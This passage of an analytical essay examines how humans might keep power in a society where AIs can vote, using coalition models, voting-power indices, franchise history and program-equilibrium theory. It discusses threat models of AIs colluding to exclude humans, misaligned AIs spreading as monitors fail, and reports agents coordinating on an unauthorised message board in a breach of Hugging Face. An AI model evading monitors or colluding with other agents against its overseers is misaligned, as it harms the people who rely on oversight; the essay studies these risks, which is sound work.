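| North has 25 AIs and 30 humans | 55 to 45 | South wins, 35 to 25 |

The last case is the only one in which any AIs would lose by disenfranchising humans. The 25 northern AIs win because of their human neighbours, so they have a selfish reason to defend the human vote. In the second case, humans are spread evenly, so their votes cancel out and neither group of AIs needs them, even though an even spread looks like the ideal cross-cutting division.

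The last case gives the southern AIs an extra reason to exclude humans. White Republicans in the American South, who relied on Black votes, were in the same position as the northern AIs and could not prevent disfranchisement.

Cross-cutting ties can also work through loyalty. In Mali, a custom called cousinage makes people with certain surnames "cousins", who may tease each other and owe each other help. Many of these ties connect different ethnic groups. In *Cross-Cutting Cleavages and Ethnic Voting* (2010), Thad Dunning and Lauren Harrison showed people in the capital, Bamako, a video of a supposed parliamentary candidate giving a speech. They varied the candidate's surname, which told viewers whether he shared their ethnicity and whether he was a cousin. Viewers rated a cousin from another ethnic group about as highly as a non-cousin from their own.

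This is good evidence that a tie across a boundary can offset the boundary's effect, at least on people's opinion of a candidate. But Malians have practised cousinage for centuries, while humans and AIs would have to rely on newer ties, such as owning a firm together, and we cannot infer from the experiment how strong those would be.

### Losers who expect to win later

Pluralists think that certain patterns of disagreement make a democracy stable. Social choice theorists, who study collective decisions mathematically, find that essentially the same patterns leave majority rule without a stable outcome. Miller (1983) noticed this conflict in *Pluralism and Social Choice* and suggested that unstable majorities may help keep the political system stable, because today's losers have a reason to stay in it.

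Suppose models A and B and a human bloc have equal votes and must choose among three tax plans. A prefers plan 1, then 2, then 3. B prefers 2, then 3, then 1. The humans prefer 3, then 1, then 2. A and the humans would vote for plan 1 over plan 2, A and B for plan 2 over plan 3, and B and the humans for plan 3 over plan 1. Whichever plan is in force, two blocs would vote to replace it with the same alternative. Each bloc is on the winning side in two of the three contests, so a bloc that loses this year has a fair chance of winning next year.

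In a later paper, *Pluralism, Separable Preferences, and Social Choice* (1992), Miller defines a permanent loser as a voter on the losing side in every comparison between two options. He proves that a cycle like this one cannot occur if there is a permanent loser. If society divides into two blocs that disagree about everything, every member of the smaller bloc is a permanent loser. Humans would be permanent losers if politics consisted only of disputes between humans and a united AI majority.

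Cycles seem to be unusual in practice. Grofman and Uhlaner write that observers almost never find them, and Feld and Grofman agree that they are very rare, though some may go undetected. This weakens Miller's explanation of why democracies are stable, but humans could escape permanent defeat without a cycle. In one of Miller's examples, three voters have different favourites and all rank the same compromise second. The compromise beats every other option, and no voter is on the losing side of every comparison.

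However, avoiding permanent defeat may not help humans much. Humans who lost every vote about property but won one about street lighting would not be permanent losers under Miller's definition. The argument also assumes that losers keep their vote. If A and B can disenfranchise humans while they hold a majority together, they can end the rotation when it suits them.

### When two votes are worth a third of the power

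A **deciding partner** is a member whose joining turns a losing coalition into a winning one. The Shapley-Shubik index, which Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik published in 1954, measures a member's power by how often it is the deciding partner when members join one by one. The index is the share of all possible joining orders in which the member's arrival gives the coalition enough votes to win.

Suppose winning takes 51 of 100 votes, two rival AI blocs have 49 each, and humans have 2. No bloc can win alone, but any two can win together, so the second to join a coalition always decides the outcome. Humans join second in two of the six possible orders, so by this measure they have a third of the power, as much as either AI bloc.

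Suppose there are three AI blocs, with 33, 33 and 32 votes, and humans still have 2. Any two AI blocs can win without humans, while one AI bloc and the humans have at most 35 votes. Humans are never the deciding partner, so their power is zero.

From 1958 until the European Economic Community enlarged in 1973, Luxembourg had a vote in the Community's Council but could never decide the result when a qualified majority was required. A qualified majority took 12 votes. France, Germany and Italy had four each, Belgium and the Netherlands two each, and Luxembourg one. Luxembourg could decide the result only if the others cast exactly 11 votes in favour, which was impossible because each of them had an even number of votes.

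The next table shows how sensitive human power is to the way AIs divide the other 98 votes.

| Votes of the AI blocs | Share of power for humans with 2 votes |
|---|---|
| 49, 49 | 33% |
| 50, 48 | 17% |
| 51, 47 | 0% |
| 33, 33, 32 | 0% |
| 49, 25, 24 | 17% |
| 49 blocs with 2 votes each | 2% |

Suppose two AI blocs, A and B, have 49 votes each and humans have 2. Any two of the three can form a majority, so humans have a third of the power. If two votes move from B to A, A has a majority by itself and humans have no power. Humans can also have power when there are three AI blocs. If the blocs have 49, 25 and 24 votes, the largest needs one partner, and humans can fill that role as well as either of the other blocs. If AIs divide into many small blocs, as Madison would recommend, humans' power matches their share of the vote. That may protect humans from a permanent majority, but it gives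 them little to bargain with.

A small bloc can rarely count on such a close balance. There are 99 ways to divide 98 votes between A and B, and humans with 2 votes have any power in only 3 of them. With 10 votes, humans would have some power in 11 of the 91 possible divisions, and with 30 votes, in 31 of 71.

The index gives equal weight to every order in which members could join a coalition, so it doesn't reflect who is willing to work with whom. If A and B refused to cooperate, humans would be in every winning coalition and could demand far more than a third of the benefits. If A and B always preferred each other, humans would get nothing, though their index would still be 33%.

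To use this power, humans also have to vote together and be willing to change sides, which makes it hard for them to rely on cross-cutting divisions at the same time. If humans are loyal to different AI blocs, they cannot offer either bloc their combined votes, and a bloc that is sure of its human supporters doesn't need to make concessions to keep them.

### Rivals who extended the vote

Competition between rulers can bring outsiders into the selectorate. In 1866, a Liberal government in Britain failed to pass a bill extending the vote and resigned. The Conservatives took over without a majority in the House of Commons, but in 1867 they passed a more generous bill, accepting many amendments from radical Liberals. The Second Reform Act roughly doubled the electorate, mainly by admitting urban working men. Many historians think Benjamin Disraeli, who led the Conservatives in the Commons, chiefly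 wanted to outdo the Liberals on reform, though he lost the next election.

In *Why Did the Elites Extend the Suffrage?* (2004), Alessandro Lizzeri and Nicola Persico explain why existing voters might want to share the vote even if nobody threatens them. Suppose a town has ten voters and a budget of 12 units (the numbers are invented). A politician can spend the budget on a sewer worth 1.5 units to each resident, or win a majority by giving six voters 2 units each. Those six prefer the money, so the town gets no sewer. The ten voters then average 1.2 units each, less than the 1.5 they would have had from the sewer, and none of them knows who will be among the six next time.

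If ten more residents get the vote, a majority requires eleven voters, and dividing the budget among them gives each only about 1.1 units. The sewer is now the more popular promise. All ten original voters expect to be better off, so they have reason to support the reform. Lizzeri and Persico link this to Victorian Britain, where towns spent more on public health works as the electorate grew.

Rival AI blocs might similarly want a large electorate so that politicians can't buy small majorities. But they could enlarge the electorate by giving the vote to more AIs instead of humans, and those AIs might also be more likely to agree with them about which public goods to fund.

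Dawn Teele's *Forging the Franchise* (2018) attributes women's suffrage in Britain, France and the United States partly to competition between parties. Politicians supported suffrage when they needed new voters and expected women to vote for them, and a strong suffrage movement made that expectation more credible. In France, the Radicals in the Senate blocked suffrage between the world wars because they thought women would vote for parties close to the Catholic Church, and Frenchwomen didn't get the vote until 1944.

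Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson put more weight on threat. In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000), they argue that elites conceded the vote to prevent revolution. Crowds demanding reform had broken into Hyde Park in 1866, and reformers defied a government ban to meet there again in May 1867. Another explanation is that groups gain the vote when they are useful. Britain first gave many women the vote in 1918, after women had replaced men in factories during the First World War.

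These explanations are compatible, because a party has more reason to court a group that can also strike or riot. This makes the history less encouraging for humans who have lost their other leverage. British workers and women also had many votes to offer. Rivals would compete for two human votes only if they were almost evenly matched.

### AIs that care about humans

Some AIs might protect humans because they value human welfare. Suppose three AI blocs have 45, 45 and 8 votes, humans have 2, and the smallest AI bloc cares about humans. Humans are never the deciding partner, but the caring bloc has a third of the power. It could refuse to join either large bloc unless that bloc agreed to respect human rights. Humans would then depend on the caring bloc to represent them, as children depend on their parents to vote with them in mind.

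The difficulty is that caring costs resources. Mohseni models a population of AI variants that grow in proportion to the resources they keep. A caring variant leaves humans a share x_a and keeps 1 − x_a. A misaligned variant leaves humans nothing, but monitors catch it with probability q and take away a fraction σ of its resources, so it keeps 1 − σq on average. Misaligned variants that start out rare will spread if and only if

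σq < x_a.

For example, suppose caring AIs leave humans 10% of the resources and monitors take half of what a misaligned AI has. If monitors catch 30% of misaligned AIs, the expected penalty is 15%, which is more than the 10% that caring AIs give up, so the caring AIs persist. If monitors catch only 15%, the penalty falls to 7.5% and misaligned AIs spread.

The monitors may themselves be AIs from the same population. As misaligned variants spread, fewer monitors do their job, and detection falls from q₀ to q₀(1 − z), where z is the misaligned share. There is then a tipping point at

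z† = 1 − x_a/(σq₀).

Below this share, misaligned variants die out, and above it they take over.

| Share left to humans (x_a) | Expected penalty when nearly all AIs care (σq₀) | Tipping point |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 15% | 67% |
| 10% | 15% | 33% |
| 14% | 15% | 7% |
| 10% | 8% | None: misaligned AIs spread from any start |

More generous AIs are easier to displace, because an AI that gives nothing has a bigger advantage over them. If humans or other outsiders did the monitoring, detection would not fall as misaligned AIs spread, and a 15% penalty would protect AIs that gave away 10%, whatever the initial mix of AIs. Humans would then be useful to caring AIs, at least while humans could still tell which AIs were misaligned. Mohseni expects detection to become harder as AIs become more capable.

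The model doesn't specify how fast this happens, and it could be slow. With no penalties and a gift of 10%, a caring AI's resources would grow about 500-fold in the time a misaligned AI's grew a thousandfold. Misaligned AIs that began with 1% of the resources would need nearly seven such periods to reach half. Companies that quickly replaced one model with another could change the mix much faster. In Mohseni's simulation of rising capability, average human welfare falls below its pre-AI level three-quarters of the way along the path if the mix of variants is fixed, and less than a third of the way along if selection is fast.

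AIs that value human welfare may also leave the giving to each other, since each benefits when another gives. Mohseni proves that, in equilibrium, an AI gives only if every AI that cares more has already given everything it has. Givers grow more slowly than the rest, so if any AI with resources cares too little, the human share eventually falls until humans are no better off than they were before AI, even if another AI is devoted to protecting them. These results are about resources, though. If the law fixed a caring bloc's votes, the bloc could remain the deciding partner while it grew relatively poorer.

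### Disagreement as the main protection

A more sweeping version of the pluralist case doesn't require any AI to care about humans. In the self-published working paper *The Many Kings Problem* (2026), Yooin Song, an independent researcher in Seoul, argues that humans may survive because AIs cannot agree to get rid of them. The "kings" are powerful AIs, none of which has the authority to settle disputes among the others.

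Song thinks greater intelligence would not end these disputes. AIs would disagree about who may suspend the rules, whose interpretation is final and why anyone should be bound by the founding of their order. Evidence cannot settle such questions, so more intelligent AIs would only produce better arguments for rival answers. The divisions would also persist because factions that refused to compromise would drive harder bargains than flexible ones.

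For support, Song cites a mathematical result about combining judgements. Suppose three AI judges are deciding whether to take some human land. They agree to take it only if they need it and the law permits it. The first judge thinks both conditions hold, the second thinks only that they need the land, and the third thinks only that the law permits it. A majority accepts each condition, but a majority rejects taking the land.

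This shows that majority judgements can be inconsistent, but the judges can still act. Humans keep the land if the judges vote on the conclusion, but lose it if the judges vote on each condition and derive the conclusion from the results. The theorem that Song cites rules out any procedure that meets all of several reasonable requirements, but a group can always drop one of them.

The essay's larger mistake is to assume that AIs would have to be unanimous to act against humans. A winning coalition would suffice, as would a single faction strong enough to act while the rest argue. AIs that disagreed about every constitutional question might still all want human farmland.

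The essay more usefully suggests that rival AIs might keep humans as arbiters. If two rivals each refused to let the other have the final word, they might accept a human court because it belonged to neither. The judges would not have to be cleverer than the AIs, as long as both sides expected the ruling to end the dispute. Song admits that humans would be too slow for emergencies, and that a court loses its value once the parties start to ignore it. The essay offers online platforms and automated protocols as early evidence, but people are still behind most of the disputes in both.

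Song also concedes that AIs might end their disagreements by merging, or by training one model to imitate another. Because a few companies now dominate the development of advanced AI, Song does not think lasting pluralism is the most likely outcome. So the essay is mainly an argument for keeping AIs diverse, despite its confident claim that they cannot agree.

### Settling without humans, or finding a substitute

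Rivalry between AIs protects humans only while it continues. In the example with 49, 49 and 2 votes, A and B can stop competing for humans' support at any time and divide everything between themselves. If humans had been receiving a third of the benefits, A and B could split that third. The larger the humans' share, the more A and B gain by excluding them.

American parties came close to doing this in 1877. Democrats accepted the Republican Rutherford Hayes as the winner of a disputed presidential election, and he withdrew the federal troops protecting the last Republican governments in the South. Historians disagree about how explicit the bargain was, but the two parties avoided a dangerous conflict, and Black Southerners, whose votes had kept those governments in office, lost federal protection.

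A and B could also find another partner. Suppose two of B's copies break away, leaving the AI blocs with 49, 47 and 2 votes. A can now win with any one of the other three blocs. Human power falls from a third to a sixth, and A can ask humans and the breakaway copies which of them will accept less. If humans have nothing to offer but their votes, A can replace them as easily as an employer can replace workers who undercut each other.

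A could also gain a majority without B splitting. If the law gave each new copy a vote, A could make three more copies and outvote B and the humans together, 52 to 51. Even if copying were limited, A could try to persuade some of B's voters, and it would need only two of them to rule alone.

Humans could make a settlement between AI blocs A and B less attractive by accepting a smaller share for their votes. If they accepted 5 units of every 100, A could keep 95 by ruling with them, compared with 50 by sharing equally with B. B would have the same option, so each bloc would have reason to break its agreement with the other. The rivalry would therefore continue for as long as neither bloc could bind itself to reject the humans' offer.

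## Whether AIs can make binding agreements that humans cannot join

A **binding agreement** is one that the parties cannot later break, or that someone enforces if they try. Acemoglu and colleagues' model of ruling coalitions assumes that no such agreements exist, and much of humans' safety in the model depends on that assumption.

In the earlier example, K, L and the humans excluded J, even though K (with 50 units of power) and L (with 45) had a majority without the humans. They kept the humans only because K would otherwise have thrown out L. If K could bind itself not to throw out L, the two would rule alone. K's share of the prize would rise from 47% to 53%, and L's from 42% to 47%.

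Binding agreements among AIs would also remove other protections for humans. Weaker AIs that refused to rob humans, for fear that stronger AIs would rob them next, could demand a guarantee against this before taking part. An AI bloc that lost its human trading partners could accept compensation, because it could count on the payments continuing. Two rival AI blocs with 49 votes each could agree on an equal split and ignore whatever humans offered for their 2 votes.

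Humans would still have leverage over AIs that needed human work or feared human sabotage, because those AIs would lose by excluding humans, however much they trusted each other. But the AIs would bargain as one party, so humans could no longer play them off against each other.

Binding agreements could also help humans, because an AI could use one to commit permanently to protecting them. The danger arises if AIs can make such agreements with each other but not with humans.

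### Three ways to make a promise hold

Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that AIs could guarantee their agreements by inspecting each other's minds, jointly building a successor, or merging. On the website of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, they add that AIs whose minds were too hard to inspect could redesign themselves to be easier to read. They grant that this sounds like a lot of trouble, but they think the ability to guarantee a deal could be enormously valuable to AIs.

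Fusion would be the most complete solution, because afterwards there would be no separate parties to break the agreement. If J wanted to prove theorems and K wanted to build telescopes, the merged AI might divide its resources between the two aims in proportion to the power each had contributed. The merger itself would be risky, because J could secretly keep a copy of its old self that later tried to take over what K had contributed.

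### Programs that read each other

The first method has the most developed theory. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the term **program equilibrium** in 2004, but *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2022) traces the idea back to at least 1984. Each player in a game submits a computer program instead of choosing an action. Each program receives the text of the other program and then chooses its player's action. Two programs form an equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different one.

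Suppose J and K have excluded everyone else, and each must decide once, at the same time, whether to honour their pact or attack. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) uses the payoffs below for an ordinary prisoner's dilemma.

| | K honours the pact | K attacks |
|---|---|---|
| J honours the pact | J 2, K 2 | J −1, K 3 |
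| J attacks | J 3, K −1 | J 0, K 0 |

Without programs, both attack and get nothing, for the same reason as in Salib and Goldstein's game. Suppose instead that each submits a program that honours the pact if the other program's text is identical to its own, and otherwise attacks. Both programs then honour the pact, and each bloc gets 2. If K submits anything else, J's program attacks and K gets 0 at best. K therefore has no reason to change its program, even though the two will never meet again and there is no court to punish a breach. Cooperation isn't guaranteed, because two programs that always attack are also an equilibrium.

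Copies of one AI model might easily pass the test of identical text, which no human could pass. The test is too strict for different models, since a single extra space would make them fail. Oesterheld and colleagues study a looser version in which each program learns only how similar the other is to itself. Closely related models might reach agreements this way that less closely related ones could not.

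*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bárász, Christiano, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2014) removed the need for the programs to be similar. Its program honours the pact if it can prove that the other program will too. Two such programs don't wait for each other forever, because of a result in logic called Löb's theorem. If there were a proof of the statement "both programs honour the pact", both programs would find it and honour the pact, so the statement would be true. Löb's theorem states that a formal system that can prove this link, from the existence of a proof to the truth of the statement, can also prove the statement itself. The proof therefore exists, and both programs find it if they search long enough. Nobody can exploit such a program, because it never honours a pact with an attacker.

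Agreements that rely on programs simulating each other can be harder to sustain when a coalition has more than two members, as many do. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) discusses a program that simulates its opponent and copies what it does. To avoid an endless chain of simulations, the program sometimes honours the agreement without checking, say 10% of the time. With two parties, each simulation starts an average of 0.9 new ones, so the chain soon ends. With three, each program has to simulate two others, so each simulation starts an average of 1.8 new ones and the number can grow without limit. To prevent that, the programs would have to honour the agreement without checking at least half the time, which would leave them open to attack. This rules out the simplest program of this kind, though perhaps not more elaborate ones.

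### What neural networks lack

All these programs are short enough to read, and a proof can establish what each will do. Present AI systems are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers. Assadi points out that such networks are opaque even to themselves and resemble brains more than formally verifiable software. He doubts that sharing weights would give AIs a clear advantage over humans, whose brains can be scanned.

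A theorem by Duclaux and colleagues shows why opacity matters. If each party could replace its program with one that looks the same to the other party but acts differently, the programs would add nothing to what the parties could achieve without them. In the example above, J and K would attack each other again. A neural network with a hidden tendency to betray its partner is such a replacement. Testing it in advance would help only if the network couldn't distinguish a test from the real occasion.

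AIs might still cooperate with partial information about each other. Duclaux and colleagues simulated populations of eight short programs and varied how much each could learn about which of the eight it was facing. Programs that required 80% confidence about their opponent all ended up attacking when the information removed 47% of their uncertainty, but every population reached full cooperation when it removed 48%. For programs that required only 50% confidence, the threshold was 14% or 7%, depending on the type of information. Programs that required certainty needed complete information.

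These percentages don't apply to neural networks, because an AI facing an unfamiliar one has no list of eight possibilities to choose from. Duclaux and colleagues acknowledge that their toy programs differ from language models. They expect that research into the internal workings of neural networks would help AIs predict one another. Humans also want this research to check whether AIs are safe, so the tools that let humans oversee AIs might also let AIs trust each other enough to exclude humans.

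An AI would also have to show that the network its partner inspected is the one now making decisions. Cryptography can do this without revealing the weights, but it requires much more computation. *The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, 2026) measured an overhead of 110 to 190 times for one class of operations in a neural network. If the whole computation slowed down that much, a decision that took a second would take two or three minutes. AIs could wait that long when signing a treaty, but not for every decision they made under it.

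An AI whose weights have been inspected may still value the same outcome differently at different times. Guo argues that standard truthful auctions, which are meant to make honest bidding the best policy, fail for language-model agents because the value these agents place on an outcome depends on the prompt. An AI that had checked its partner's weights would therefore also need to know what instructions the partner was receiving, and from whom.

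A simpler approach is for two AIs to give control of particular assets to a short program that both can read, instead of reading each other's minds. Current models can already read such programs to some extent. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave language models 239 strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model was right 88% of the time after the researchers removed comments and revealing names from the code, and newer models would probably do better. In a separate experiment, agents wrote and revised their own programs, and those told to deceive did not do much better than their opponents. A treaty program could control a shared fund or a stock of weapons, but it couldn't stop J from secretly building new ones.

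### Secrets and hidden flaws

Assadi's broader objection, that private information and the difficulty of commitment can keep even rational bargainers from reaching agreement, also applies to inspection. Suppose J has found a flaw in K's defences that gives it an 80% chance of winning a war, while K believes the odds are even. A war would destroy a fifth of everything they own. J therefore expects 64% of the total from fighting and K expects 40%. Together these exceed 100%, so no settlement can satisfy both. If J revealed the flaw, K would accept anything above 16%, but K could also repair the flaw, and J would lose its advantage. This gives AIs a reason to refuse full inspection, because a partner that searched J's mind for dishonesty would also find its secrets.

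Assadi finds "treaty bots", AIs that the parties to an agreement design together to enforce it, the most intriguing proposal. In the earlier case, J and K are the only AI blocs, with 60 and 50 units of power, and humans have 12. J and K could not rule without the humans, because J would then throw K out. If each bloc gives a tenth of its power to a treaty bot that always sides with whoever is attacked, J has 54 units left, K has 45 and the bot has 11. Once the humans are gone, J cannot attack K successfully, because K and the bot have 56 units between them. The bot now protects K, as the humans used to, and each bloc has given up fairly little power.

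But if J had secretly built in a back door, J and the bot would have 65 units against K's 45. Assadi lists this as one reason treaty bots might fail. Another is that a less skilled party might not be able to inspect them. K gets 41% of the prize if it shares power with J and the humans, and would get 45% under the treaty, assuming the bot takes nothing for itself. K should therefore sign only if it thinks the chance of a fatal flaw is below about 10%, which is also the humans' share of total power. The less AIs would gain by excluding humans, the more certain they need to be that the enforcer is sound.

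This protects humans only while K has a safe alternative. If humans had fewer than 10 units, J could exclude K as well as the humans, and K would have reason to sign even a doubtful treaty.

Assadi concludes that coordination among AIs will improve but remain imperfect. This is plausible for AIs built on present methods. It is less convincing for AIs that could redesign themselves, because they would have a reason to become easy to verify, which would make them more attractive partners. But an AI would have to be sure that its redesigned successor still shared its aims, and we don't know how hard that would be.

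### What present AI agents do

In *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) let six language-model agents form teams to answer a question. Two agents ran on GPT-4, two on Claude 3 and two on Llama 3. In each round, one agent could move to another team or work alone. A run ended when no agent chose to move, in which case the teams counted as stable, or after 30 rounds. The table shows the results of 400 runs with each method of questioning the agents.

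| How the agents decided | Runs that ended in a stable grouping |
|---|---|
| They answered directly | 41.8% |
| They reasoned step by step | 58.4% |
| They worked through questions about skills, gains and costs | 73.2% |

With the third method, groups made up entirely of Claude 3 agents were stable 81.2% of the time, compared with 78.5% for GPT-4 and 62.3% for Llama 3. Stability rose with how consistently agents gave the same answer when asked again. Agents that often change their answers make poor allies, so more consistent models might form more durable coalitions.

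But stability here means only that no single agent said it wanted to leave. It does not show that the teams were self-enforcing, because the agents had no power to throw anyone out. The researchers also set the payoffs with a formula that made working alone by far the best choice.

Under that formula, a GPT-4 agent would earn about 0.57 alone and at most about 0.19 in a pair. So the teams that lasted did so because their members said they were content, even though each would have earned more by leaving. The models also date from 2024, and each team had only one question to answer.

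In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) found that agents tended to cooperate in both games studied when given the opportunity, but caution that the results depended on the prompt, the context and the model. If a new prompt could dissolve an alliance of AIs, that alliance would be a weak basis for ruling a society.

A much larger joint effort took place outside any study of coalitions in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing agents on cybersecurity tasks, some of them impossible. About 1,200 agents communicated on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined an attack on the AI platform Hugging Face, according to TechCentral.ie's *Hundreds of agents went rogue in lead up to Hugging Face breach*. The figures come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written by two staff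 members of the research nonprofit and a contractor from Redwood Research.

Some agents gave up their own success to help the group. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) describes one that wrote it should obey the collective, tried to delay, and then apparently agreed to an experiment that would make it fail individually. Agents like this might not need binding agreements, because an agent willing to accept its own removal for the good of the group would not be deterred by the fear of being thrown out next.

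The incident shows that hundreds of agents can act together without an enforceable agreement, even when their developer has tried to keep them apart. It is much weaker evidence about whether they could share power. All the agents came from one company and worked on similar tasks for a matter of days. They had no prize to divide, so none of them could have gained by expelling the others. The totals also don't show whether the other 500 or so refused to take part. A lasting political coalition would have to survive disputes over shares, changes in its members' relative strength, and offers from outsiders. Neither this incident nor the team experiments tested any of these.

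### Whether humans could sign too

Humans would benefit from being able to join binding agreements. In the example with 49, 49 and 2 votes, humans could accept a smaller share than B, so they might well reach a deal with A before B does. But if humans cannot check A's promise, they have to worry that A will use their votes to disenfranchise B and then abandon the humans too. If B can check it, the only reliable deal is between A and B.

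In the case of K and L, being able to sign would not help humans, because K and L have a majority without them. Humans would need some other leverage to give the AIs a reason to include them.

Yudkowsky and Soares think humans could not help design a joint successor, because they would not know how to propose a trustworthy mind or tell a fair proposal from an attempt to cheat them. Weaker AIs might have the same difficulty, which would give them a reason to join humans in insisting on simpler agreements.

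Checking an agreement can be much easier than designing it. Duclaux and colleagues had AI agents write most of a 159,000-line formal version of their theory. Nobody has to trust those agents, because Lean, a proof-checking program, verifies every step. Humans could similarly accept a treaty program they could never have written, if it came with a machine-checked proof and they understood what the proof claimed. This would work for a short program that controlled a shared fund, but nobody yet knows how to state "this system will not betray humans" precisely enough to prove it for a neural network.

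Humans could instead appoint an AI to inspect agreements for them, but then they would have to trust the inspector. METR's investigators, for example, did not have time to read the records by hand, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. According to Mother Jones, they noticed no lies in its analysis but were not confident that they would have detected any. An AI representative that humans could fully trust could negotiate on equal terms with other AIs, but to get one, humans would first have to solve much of the problem that makes a treaty necessary.

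The other parties would need to trust humans as well. A human government can promise to respect AI property, but voters can later elect one that breaks the promise. An AI representative with irrevocable authority could make the promise credible, but humans could not then dismiss the representative if it served them badly.

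## Voting rules and entrenched rights as barriers

Humans and AIs might try to write their promises to each other into a constitution. A constitution can give one group a veto, limit another group's votes, or require a two-thirds vote for certain changes, so that a later majority cannot easily undo what an earlier one agreed. Such rules can make it harder to narrow the coalition, but some could also make it easier for AIs to exclude humans.

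The simplest barrier is to let AIs own property, make contracts and sue, but not vote. They then cannot outvote humans however many copies they make. But humans may decide to give them the vote. Suppose one human party has 52 supporters and another has 48, and ten AIs would vote for the smaller party. If that party came to power, it could give those AIs the vote and lead 58 to 52 from then on. Competition between parties helped to widen the British electorate in 1867. Similarly, an ordinary law against AI voting would last only until a human majority saw an advantage in repealing it.

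### Votes for members that can copy themselves

Giving AIs the vote would require counting them. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar point out that "one person, one vote" assumes we can count persons and that each remains a single person over time. These assumptions rarely cause difficulty with humans. But an AI might split into many identical copies, merge them again, or restore itself from a backup, and it seems unclear how many persons it would then be or how many votes it should have.

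Every simple way of counting voters has a flaw. In a society of 100 humans, 40 copies of model A and 30 copies of model B, humans have a majority if each human and each copy has one vote, but A can outvote everyone else by making 91 more copies. Making new copies wait to vote, as human children do, would only delay this. If the number of copies doubles every year, so will the number of AI voters once the waiting period has passed.

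If each model has one vote, humans outnumber AIs by 100 to 2, and A's developer has a reason to release a hundred slightly different versions. An official would have to decide how different two models must be to count as two voters. Mergers create the opposite problem. If a merged model keeps both votes, models can merge to form a permanent alliance. If it loses one, they can stay separate and privately agree to vote together.

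A third method is to give all AIs together a fixed total, say 70 votes. Humans then keep their majority however many copies AIs make. But if each copy gets an equal share of the 70 votes, A can take votes from B by copying itself, so weaker AIs would also want each bloc's share fixed. These numbers would have to be protected from later revision. Under any of these methods, a company that can retrain a model may in effect control its votes.

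### A human chamber

Letting humans and AIs vote separately would also avoid the counting problem. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar ask, but don't try to answer, whether the two groups would share one constitution or live as two peoples, each with its own principles of justice, and whether a human could then opt into the AIs' constitution. A legislature with a human chamber that must approve every law would fall between a shared constitution and full separation.

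A veto can greatly increase human power. In an earlier example, three AI blocs had 33, 33 and 32 votes and humans had 2. Humans were never the deciding partner. If every law needed human consent as well as 51 votes, humans would decide the outcome whenever they joined after at least two AI blocs. That happens in half of all joining orders, so their Shapley-Shubik power would rise from zero to 50%.

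The veto protects humans only from harm that requires a new law. AIs could still outbid humans for land and energy under existing laws, and humans would need AI votes to pass a law to stop this. If humans used the veto to extract large concessions, AIs would also have more reason to abolish it.

Humans also have to understand what they are vetoing. In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) argues that theories of government assume rulers and ruled have roughly comparable minds. A legislature can supervise a central bank because it can judge the bank's performance and take back its powers. This control could fail if the bank understood the legislature far better than the legislature understood the bank. Rost therefore proposes that using an override should never require abilities that the body holding it lacks.

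A human chamber faced with a 10,000-page bill would fail this test unless it had AI advisers. It could refuse any bill it didn't understand, but it might then have to refuse most bills, including ones that humans needed.

Adding more safeguards may not help much. Rost finds that checks which work independently when the gap in ability is modest begin to fail together when it is extreme, because they all depend on the same capacity for oversight. Suppose, as an invented example, that a chamber, a court and an auditor would each miss a dangerous clause 10% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, all three miss it once in a thousand cases. But if they all rely on the same AI to read the bill, they all miss it whenever that AI does, which could be one time in ten.

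### Why a higher threshold can exclude humans

A supermajority rule, which requires more than a simple majority of the votes, makes it harder to exclude humans from the original group. If exclusion required two-thirds of the votes, AIs with 60% could not exclude them. The rule seems safer than a veto in that humans don't have to do anything special. But it also makes it harder to throw members out of a smaller group that takes over, so those members have less to fear from each other. For this reason, a higher requirement does not necessarily produce a larger coalition, as Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin showed in their 2008 paper on ruling coalitions.

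The earlier example with three AI blocs shows how this could affect humans. J has 60 units of power, K has 50, L has 45 and humans have 12. Under majority rule, K and L keep humans because K would otherwise expel L. The table uses Acemoglu and colleagues' rule for the same four blocs with higher thresholds. Each threshold also applies to any later expulsion.

| Share of remaining power needed to expel others | Who ends up ruling |
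|---|---|
| More than 50% | K, L and humans |
| More than 55% | K and L |
| More than 60% | J and L |
| More than two-thirds | All four |
| More than 75% | J, K and L |
| More than 95% | All four |

K and L together have 57% of the power, so they can still take over when the threshold is 55%. K then has only 53% of the remaining power and cannot expel L, so L no longer needs the humans. The higher threshold gives K and L a guarantee that would otherwise require a binding agreement.

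Under a two-thirds rule, no two blocs have enough power to take over. The three AIs, J, K and L, could together expel the humans, but J and L would then hold 68% of the remaining power and could expel K, so K refuses. Under a 75% rule, J and L could not expel K afterward, so the three AIs exclude the humans. Under a 95% rule, the humans are safe again because the AIs together hold only 93%, which in effect gives the humans a veto.

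A constitution could avoid some of this by requiring the higher threshold only for removing humans. If AIs could still expel each other by a simple majority, L would have the same reason to fear K as before and would want to keep the humans. This applies the reasoning of Acemoglu and colleagues' model to a case it doesn't cover, since the model uses one threshold throughout. However, AIs drafting a constitution would presumably prefer that the higher threshold protect them as well.

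### Rules that survive a vote on themselves

Members can also vote to change the threshold. Barbera and Jackson (2000), in *Choosing How to Choose*, call a voting rule **self-stable** if no alternative has enough support to replace it under that same rule. If a change needs s votes, this means that fewer than s voters prefer any one alternative.

In their model, voters choose the voting rule when each knows only the probability that he or she will favour a later proposal over the status quo. Voters who expect to favour more changes prefer a lower threshold for passing them.

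We can apply this to a society with three AI blocs and two human blocs, each with one vote. Each AI bloc has a 90% chance of favouring any given change and each human bloc has a 10% chance, independently of the other blocs. The table shows how often each bloc would get the outcome it wanted.

| Votes needed for a change | Each AI bloc gets its way | Each human bloc gets its way |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 91% | 12% |
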